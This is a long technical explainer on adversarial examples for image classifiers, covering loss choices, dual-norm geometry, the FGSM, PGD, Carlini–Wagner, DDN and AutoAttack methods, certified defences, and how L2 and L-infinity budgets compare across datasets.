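An attack that keeps the image with the higher loss can keep one that is still classified correctly and discard one that is misclassified. The label must be correct if the loss is below ln 2, or 0.69, because the right class then has over half the probability. With m classes, the label must be wrong if the loss exceeds ln m, because the right class then has a probability below 1/m. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this upper threshold is 2.30, and a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 is not enough to determine whether the attack has worked. With only two classes, both thresholds are ln 2, so this ambiguous range does not exist.

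The margin loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. An attacker who could find its maximum within the allowed distance of the original input would find an error whenever one existed there. In practice, the search follows gradients and may stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though it is higher elsewhere.

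The choice of surrogate objective affects how often an attack succeeds and how much it changes the image. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST. One used the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit, and another used the same gap between probabilities. Both reach zero exactly when the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class. With randomly chosen targets and the same method of keeping pixels valid, the logit version succeeded on every image and the probability version on 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but with an average L2 distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit gap.

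No surrogate loss works best on every model. Antoniou and colleagues built an attack that switches between losses during the search, and it outperformed the single-loss versions on all 25 defended models they tested.

### A linear classifier with two inputs

For a linear classifier, both forms have exact solutions. Let the score be w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where a positive score means the correct class and a negative score the other class. Suppose w = (3, 4) and an image has a score of 1. The attacker must lower the score by this amount, called the margin, to reach the boundary.

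A perturbation δ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker needs this sum to equal −1. Many perturbations achieve that, and which one is smallest depends on the norm.

| Perturbation | Change in score | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.36 − 0.64 = −1 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.160 |
| (−1/7, −1/7) | −3/7 − 4/7 = −1 | 0.202 | 1/7 = 0.143 |

Under L2, the best perturbation has length 1/5 and points straight at the boundary, parallel to w. It changes the second input more because that input has the larger weight. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so changing the other input by the same amount does not increase the distance. The best perturbation under L-infinity therefore changes both inputs by 1/7.

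Each perturbation brings the score to exactly zero, so an attacker must lengthen the perturbation slightly to change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their final perturbations by 2%.

The limits on pixel values can increase the smallest distance. If the first input were 0.05, the attacker could lower it by only 0.05, which would reduce the score by 0.15. The second input would then have to fall by 0.2125 to reduce the score by the remaining 0.85. The smallest L-infinity distance would rise from 0.143 to 0.2125.

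### The general rule

With any number of inputs, the attacker needs to know the largest change in score that a perturbation of norm 1 can produce. This number is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*:

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ among perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Doubling a perturbation doubles its effect on a linear score, so a budget of ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖*. To overcome a margin g, the attacker needs ε‖w‖* ≥ g. If pixel limits do not get in the way, the smallest distance is therefore

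ρ(x) = g / ‖w‖*

For L-infinity, each input can change by at most ε, so it contributes at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches the maximum total by moving every input by ε in the harmful direction. This total is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁, so the dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm. In the example, ‖w‖₁ = 7, which gives 1/7.

For L2, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The cosine is at most 1, which it reaches when the two vectors point in the same direction. The L2 norm is therefore its own dual, and ‖w‖₂ = 5 gives 1/5. To lower the score, the attacker points δ in the opposite direction to w.

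Hölder's inequality extends the rule to every Lp norm with p of at least 1. The dual of Lp is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, where 1/∞ counts as zero. The dual of L1 is therefore L-infinity, so an attacker with an L1 budget should put the whole change on the input with the largest weight. In the example, this requires changing the second input by 1/4.

This geometry predates the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) finds planes that separate two sets of data by using an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly to linear approximations of a deep network.

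With more than two classes, the attacker applies the rule to each wrong class, using the difference between its weights and those of the correct class, and takes the smallest result. The choice of norm can change which wrong class is closest. Suppose the weight differences are (3, 4) for class A and (6, 0) for class B, with a margin of 1 for each. Class B is closer under L2 (1/6 versus 1/5), but class A is closer under L-infinity (1/7 versus 1/6).

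For a two-class linear model, both forms of the attack move the input in the same direction. The maximum-loss attack moves it by the full budget ε, while the minimum-distance attack stops at the decision boundary.

### Why tiny changes add up in high dimensions

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity case to explain why adversarial examples exist. If w has n entries with an average size of m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn. The largest change in score within the budget is therefore

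ε × m × n

The limit on the change to each value stays the same as the number of values, n, grows, but the possible change in score grows in proportion to n. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by 1/255. The score can then shift by 0.03 for an MNIST image with 784 values, by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072, and by 5.9 for an ImageNet image with 150,528.

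If all the weights have the same magnitude and each pixel instead moves up or down at random, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. For the ImageNet photograph, it would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's shift. Under an L2 budget, the largest shift the attacker can cause also grows only with the square root of n, because changing more pixels leaves less of the budget for each.

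Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier that they trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. For this model, the method behind the panda image gives the exact worst-case perturbation within an L-infinity budget. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The argument depends on the margin as well as the number of inputs. Suppose we double the number of inputs by copying every pixel along with its weight, and also double b. The largest possible shift and the margin both double, so the smallest L-infinity distance stays the same. High dimension makes a linear model more vulnerable only if the margin grows more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights. The logistic regression result shows that this sum can be large enough in practice for a trained model to fail on nearly every image.

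Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear to have the same weakness as linear models, partly because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. Carlini and Wagner later found some support for this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

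Mądry and colleagues found limits to treating the network as linear. On the same two datasets, the directions of adversarial perturbations matched the gradient at the original image less closely as the perturbations grew. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against that gradient, which would lower the loss if the network were linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can also learn to resist small changes by keeping its output nearly constant around each training image while still giving different images different labels.

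## How do attacks search for a perturbation under each norm?

For a linear classifier, an attacker can calculate the best perturbation in one step. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to search. Most attacks repeat the linear calculation many times, taking small steps and keeping the image valid and close to the original.

### The fast gradient sign method

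The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method and used it to make the panda image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full budget ε. For an L2 budget, the attacker keeps the relative sizes of the entries and scales the whole gradient to length ε:

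x′ = x + ε · ∇L(x, y) / ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂

In both cases, the attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step.

A one-step attack needs only one gradient, and it is often enough against an undefended model. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper "maxout" network. It does much worse when the attacker wants a particular label. When Carlini and Wagner tested it with randomly chosen target classes and allowed any value of ε, it succeeded on only 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs. The gradient describes the loss well only near the original image, so it becomes less reliable as ε grows.

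### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack for the maximum-loss form. The attacker is climbing the loss, but the name fits because this is the same as descending the negative loss. The procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient there and take a step of size α that raises the loss.
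3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest point that does not. This is the projection.
4. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and can rerun the search from other random starting points. The norm determines the direction of the step and the form of the projection.

| | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
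| Step | α times the sign of each gradient entry | α times the gradient divided by its L2 norm |
| Projection | limit each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε | if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |

The dual-norm rule implies that each of these steps raises a linear loss as much as any step of the same size can. Their length also doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that when a model is nearly certain of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The size of the gradient changes with the loss, which makes it hard to choose a step size for the raw gradient.

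The final clipping cannot push the perturbation over the budget, because the original pixel values are already between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value. Under L2, clipping can leave part of the budget unused.

Suppose a three-pixel image is x = (0.50, 0.00, 0.70) and the random start adds 0.02 to each pixel. The gradient at that point is (6, −3, 2), which has an L2 norm of 7. The table shows how one step changes the perturbation δ, with a step size of 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.07 for L2.

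| Stage | L-infinity, ε = 0.04 | L2, ε = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
| Change in this step | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) |
| After the step | (0.05, −0.01, 0.05) | (0.08, −0.01, 0.04), norm 0.09 |
| After projection | (0.04, −0.01, 0.04) | (0.04, −0.005, 0.02), norm 0.045 |
| After clipping | (0.04, 0, 0.04) | (0.04, 0, 0.02) |

The second pixel was already black, so the attacker cannot darken it. The third pixel affects the loss a third as much as the first. The L-infinity attack still changes both by the full 0.04, while the L2 attack changes the third pixel half as much as the first.

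Extra steps make attacks more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under 20. Extra starts can help too. On their MNIST network, 40 steps from one start left accuracy at 93.2%, while 100 steps from each of 20 starts reduced it to 89.3%.

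### What the perturbations look like

An L-infinity attack tends to push nearly every value to the limit, as the best attack on a linear classifier does. PGD approaches this pattern because even a pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves by the full step α at each step. The exceptions are values already close to black or white and values whose gradient keeps changing sign. The perturbation adds an even grain across the whole picture, including plain backgrounds.

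Under L2, every change uses up some of the budget, so the attacker makes larger changes where the gradient is large. In a single step, if one value's gradient entry is ten times another's, the first value changes ten times as much. The perturbation is therefore strong in some places and almost absent in others.

### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

PGD needs a budget. The attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed look for the smallest perturbation instead. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replace the misclassification constraint with a penalty. For a target class t, the L2 attack minimises

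‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

The first quantity inside the brackets is the highest competing logit minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and from then on the attack only reduces the distance. With κ = 5, the attack continues to increase the target's logit relative to the others until it leads by 5, so the model makes the error with more confidence.

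The constant c sets how much misclassification matters relative to distance. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 1, the boundary is 0.2 away, and moving a distance d towards it reduces the score to 1 − 5d. Up to the boundary, the attack therefore minimises d² + c(1 − 5d), which is smallest at d = 2.5c. If c is below 0.08, the attack stops before it reaches the boundary. Any larger c gives the correct distance of 0.2.

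On a real network, a large c makes the first steps move towards the target class almost regardless of distance, and the search can end with a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works. Each round runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

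They keep the pixels valid by changing variables. The attack searches over a list of unrestricted numbers wᵢ and sets each pixel to

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1. For example, wᵢ = 0 gives 0.5 and wᵢ = 2 gives 0.98. Clipping the image after each step would interfere with methods such as Adam, which carry momentum from one step to the next and don't account for the change that clipping makes. In Carlini and Wagner's own comparison, though, clipping did slightly better with this objective, giving an average distance of 3.41 compared with 3.47 for tanh.

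### Why L-infinity needs a different penalty

Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent gave very poor results on the obvious L-infinity objective, minimising ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ). The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm penalty reduces the first change, but minimising f can still increase the second. After one step the changes might be 0.49 and 0.50, and the next step would swap them back, so the norm hardly falls.

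Their solution is to penalise every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over i of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.4, the two pixels contribute 0.10 and 0.09, and the penalty reduces both together. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can't get every change below τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 takes 44 reductions. PGD avoids the problem because it treats the norm as a limit rather than a quantity to reduce by gradient descent.

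### The distances they found

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported these mean distances for undefended networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their attacks succeeded on every image. For ImageNet, they tried 100 randomly chosen target classes per image. Their table labels the easiest case "untargeted" and the hardest "least likely".

| Norm and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
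| L2, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, average target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L2, hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| L-infinity, easiest target | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity, average target | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity, hardest target | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

The ImageNet distances are about as small as an image file can record. An L-infinity distance of 0.004 allows each value to change by about one brightness level. An L2 distance of 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input image, would change each value by about a sixth of a level, and rounding to whole levels would erase the change. A change that survives rounding is at least one level, so this L2 distance allows at most about 6,660 changed values, or 2.5% of the image.

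These figures showed that a change too small to see could make an accurate classifier assign a label the attacker chose, even one unrelated to the image. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could obtain any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its value by one level. Their table supports this for easy targets, but the mean change of 0.01 for the hardest ones is about two and a half levels.

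The figures are for undefended networks and are only upper bounds on the smallest distance. For example, on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method reached a distance of 0.0078, below the 0.0092 listed in the same table for Carlini and Wagner's own attack.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Rounding affects the two norms differently. An L-infinity budget is usually a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, so the lowest and highest permitted values can be stored in a file and rounding cannot take a pixel past them. Under L2, rounding can increase the distance, since a change of 0.6 of a level becomes a full level. It can also delete changes smaller than half a level, which can undo the attack. An evaluator who rounds only at the end therefore needs to recheck the distance and the label. Rony and colleagues avoid this by rounding inside every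 step of their attack, so each candidate image can be stored in a file.

### Faster minimum-distance attacks

The search for c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. Rony and colleagues found that the best value varied between MNIST images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does not use c. At each step it moves along the normalised gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a length ε, which shrinks by 5% if the current image fools the model and grows by 5% otherwise. The perturbed image therefore repeatedly crosses the decision boundary while the direction of the perturbation improves, and the attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model.

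DDN took about ten minutes to run 1,000 untargeted ImageNet attacks at 100 steps each, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours on the same hardware. With 1,000 steps, DDN reached a mean L2 distance of 1.22 for the hardest targets. Carlini and Wagner had published 2.22, which was at least 80% more than the distance needed. On untargeted MNIST attacks, however, the Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations, with a mean of 1.40 against DDN's 1.42.

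*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Its attack, FMN, first estimates ε by treating the model as linear and dividing the logit gap by the dual norm of the gradient. FMN projects the perturbation only when its norm exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε. This rescaling works badly for other norms because it restricts which nearby perturbations the attack can explore.

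*AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of such attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. DDN ranked first under L2, and versions of Auto-PGD, an improved PGD, ranked first under L-infinity. No attack found the smallest perturbation on every image. Implementations of the same attack could also perform very differently. Against ImageNet models under L2, one library's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% of the best achievable result, while the original code, which used a different loss by default, scored 36.2%.

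### AutoAttack and its successors

Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for defended models.

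Croce and Hein attributed many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, which lets it explore widely. At set checkpoints, it checks whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss and whether the best result has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

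They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits in order, it is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 5, 4 and 1 with the first class correct, this gives −1/4. Logits of 500, 400 and 100 give the same result, so a defence cannot weaken the attack just by enlarging its logits, as defensive distillation did.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then with a targeted version of the new loss for nine wrong classes. It also runs FAB, a minimum-distance attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30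 for eight. They still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent candidate to replace Auto-PGD. The attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then suppresses other classes in several stages so that one wrong class can overtake it. This helps with images where PGD reaches a high loss without causing an error. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD failed on 190 images where an attack with the Carlini–Wagner objective succeeded, and SDM failed on only 20 of those. Against four defences on the same dataset, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, SDM's average success rate was 54.3%, about four points above Auto-PGD's.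 The gain over current practice is smaller, because AutoAttack includes other attacks besides Auto-PGD. Liu and colleagues describe SDM as comparable to the full suite and say the two are stronger together. Other recent work moves away from fixed norm budgets. For example, *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) blends the outputs of ten existing attacks and evaluates the result with a measure of visual similarity.

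### Why a failed search is not proof

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered image through the model and measuring its distance from the original. A failed attack shows only that none of the images it tried caused an error. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, of which AutoAttack tries roughly 7,000.

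Following gradients works far better than guessing, but the search can end at a local maximum. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient methods would seldom find a much better result. They acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Antoniou and colleagues cite evidence that different random starts can give nearly identical model outputs, so restarting the attack may repeat much the same search.

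Later tests partly support this optimism. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model, they measured 44.0% accuracy, a fairly small drop from the reported 47.0%. Other defences fared much worse. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, but changing the loss reduced it to zero. On another, FAB fooled the model on no additional images, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, whereas Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Gradient masking can cause such differences between attacks. Running many similar attacks may not reveal them, because attacks that share an assumption tend to fail together.

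Ruling out adversarial examples requires a mathematical proof that covers every permitted perturbation. Such proofs exist for some models. For one MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy must lie between the two. Most models have no useful lower bound.

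## Why are L2 and L-infinity used, and how large are the usual budgets?

Researchers have to choose a norm and a budget before they run an attack or prove a guarantee. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) that researchers regularly default to L1, L2 or L-infinity without investigating the choice. Most of the good arguments for L2 and L-infinity concern convenience, and the one about visibility applies only to budgets much smaller than the usual ones.

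### A small enough budget guarantees invisibility

An 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore argues that a classifier should treat two inputs the same if every value differs by less than this, at least when the classes are well separated. This condition limits the largest change to any value, which is what an L-infinity budget does.

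If the original image came from an 8-bit file and every change is smaller than half a brightness level, rounding to whole levels restores the original exactly, so no difference is visible. Half a level is about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping either the L-infinity or the L2 norm below this value is enough, because no single change can exceed either norm of the whole perturbation.

The usual L-infinity budgets are four or eight levels, which is 8 or 16 times too large for this guarantee. Only experiments with people can show whether they notice changes of that size.

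Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST for a different reason. Nearly every pixel in these images is black or white and records "ink" or "no ink", so they expected a classifier to still classify the images correctly if each value moved by up to 0.25. A black pixel raised to 0.25 is still much darker than a white pixel lowered to 0.75. This reasoning supports only the claim that the label stays the same, and it doesn't extend to photographs, where the shades between black and white carry information.

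### Simple projection and comparable results

The projection step in PGD has a simple formula under L2 and L-infinity, but not under most other norms. To test norms between L1 and L2, Duhme and colleagues used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, a method that avoids projection.

In attacks on nine types of image classifier across four datasets, Lp norms with p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse perturbations, which make large changes to only a few pixels, and smooth ones, which vary gradually across the image. Sparsity and smoothness are only proxies for visibility, so this result does not show that people would find an L1.4 perturbation harder to see. It does suggest that researchers use L2 and L-infinity partly out of habit.

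A shared norm and budget also let researchers compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) noted that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed, yet it was often unclear which defences worked. Its leaderboard fixes the budget for each dataset and runs AutoAttack on every model. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because standard attacks give unreliable results for them.

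### Provable guarantees

Proving that no perturbation within a budget causes an error is hard. Croce and colleagues note that calculating exact robust accuracy under an Lp budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is efficient in every case. Researchers instead prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, and the geometry of L2 and L-infinity makes this easier.

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees under L2. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and outputs the most common label. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the overlap between the old and new clouds depends only on the L2 length of δ relative to σ. If the most common label has probability p under the noise, it must remain the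 most common for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If p rises to 99%, the distance grows to 0.58. The defender must estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, not to the original network.

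Bound propagation suits L-infinity because an L-infinity budget gives each input value its own range. The defender uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeats the calculation layer by layer up to the logits. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

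The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and the budget is 0.1, so they can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3. One logit is their sum, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the other is the first input minus the second, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, the defender cannot rule out a tie at 0.5. But the gap between the logits is always twice the second input, so it is at least 0.2. The ranges are too wide because the method bounds each logit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs, and this excess width can build up over many layers.

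Croce and colleagues say that proven bounds often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if the defender did not train the model with the proof in mind. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that defences with guarantees also often make classification much slower or do worse against actual attacks than adversarial training.

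### Does failure within the budget predict failure in practice?

Carlini and colleagues call Lp-bounded attacks a highly limited threat model that does not perfectly match real threats. They still defend it because they think a model that is weak against these attacks is "almost certainly" weak under more realistic threats. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

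Whether this follows depends on which images the realistic attacker can produce. The set of all images within the budget is called a ball. If the attacker can produce every image in the ball, the model's robust accuracy against them cannot be higher than its robust accuracy within the ball, because they can use any adversarial example in it. Someone who uploads image files to a website and can set every pixel value can produce all of these images, though they still have to find an adversarial one.

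The conclusion no longer follows if the attacker can't produce some of the images in the ball. Suppose a classifier has the score 3x₁ − 3x₂, where a positive score is correct, and an image with the values (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.3. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the values to (0.5, 0.6), which lowers the score to −0.3. But suppose a more realistic attacker can only make the lighting brighter or darker, which changes both values equally. As long as neither value reaches black or white, the score stays at 0.3, so the model is completely robust to this attacker despite being vulnerable within the ball.

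Real attackers often cannot make every change within the ball, but can make some changes outside it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust the pixels around it, but can change those under it by far more than eight levels. Such an attacker may well succeed against a model with poor Lp robustness, but showing this requires separate evidence. "Almost certainly" is therefore an empirical prediction about models and attackers, which follows logically only if the attacker can make every change within the ball.

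### Where the usual budgets came from

RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier literature. Mądry and colleagues had already used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017. RobustBench's L2 leaderboard includes models from 2019 onwards. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes 4/255 as the most common setup for ImageNet models, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still relies on models trained and tested at 4/255. RobustBench has no L2 leaderboard for ImageNet, but papers often report results for an L2 budget of 2.

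Croce and colleagues say that earlier researchers chose these thresholds so that every image in the ball should have the same true label as the original. This requirement is weaker than invisibility, but it still may not always hold. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels.

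Duhme and colleagues add that researchers often set the budget arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. They instead choose a separate budget for each norm, model and dataset, so that the attack reduces accuracy to a third of its normal value. This makes it easier to compare the perturbations that different norms produce. It would not work for ranking defences, because a more robust model would receive a larger budget.

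### Converting between L2 and L-infinity

For an image with n values, every perturbation satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

The sum of the squared changes is at least the largest square, which gives the first inequality, and at most n times the largest square, which gives the second. The two norms are equal when only one value changes. L2 reaches its upper limit when every value changes by the same amount.

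A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, or eight levels, the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to change every value by about 2.3 levels, 254 values (about 8% of the total) by eight levels each, or a single value by 127 levels, about half its range.

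Therefore, neither ball contains the other. Changing every value by eight levels breaks the L2 limit, and changing a single value by 127 levels breaks the L-infinity limit. A guarantee under one norm still implies a weaker one under the other. If randomised smoothing proves that a CIFAR-10 label cannot change within an L2 distance of 0.5, the label also cannot change within an L-infinity distance of 2.3 levels. Conversely, a guarantee at L-infinity 8/255 covers L2 distances only up to 0.031.

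Image engineers often describe the same differences with two other measures. Root-mean-square error (RMSE), the measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, is the L2 distance divided by √n. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the RMSE on a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / RMSE)

This formula assumes values run from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and halving the error adds about 6 decibels. The table shows the largest perturbation each budget permits, measured in each of these ways, for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

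| Dataset and budget | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 distance | Largest RMSE | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 8 levels | 1.74 | 8 levels | 30.1 dB |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 127 levels | 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 40.9 dB |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 4 levels | 6.09 | 4 levels | 36.1 dB |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 255 levels | 2 | 1.3 levels | 45.8 dB |

For images of a fixed size, L2, RMSE and PSNR rank perturbations identically, because each can be calculated from the others. Reporting PSNR alongside L2 therefore adds no evidence that a change is hard to see. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 distance of 0.5 has a PSNR of 40.9 decibels whether it changes one value by 127 levels or every value by 2.3.

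### How image size and pixel scale change the numbers

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8/255, whatever the image's size. The meaning of an L2 budget depends heavily on image size, because a larger image has more values to spread the change across.

| Images | Number of values | L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | L2 distance if every value changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
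| MNIST | 784 | 4.6 levels | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.33 levels | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 336 by 336 | 338,688 | 0.22 levels | 18.3 |

An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph would vanish when pixel values are rounded to whole levels. The budget would have to be 3.5 to allow the same RMSE as 0.5 does on CIFAR-10. The common ImageNet budget of 2 is therefore stricter per value than 0.5 is on CIFAR-10, although it is four times as large.

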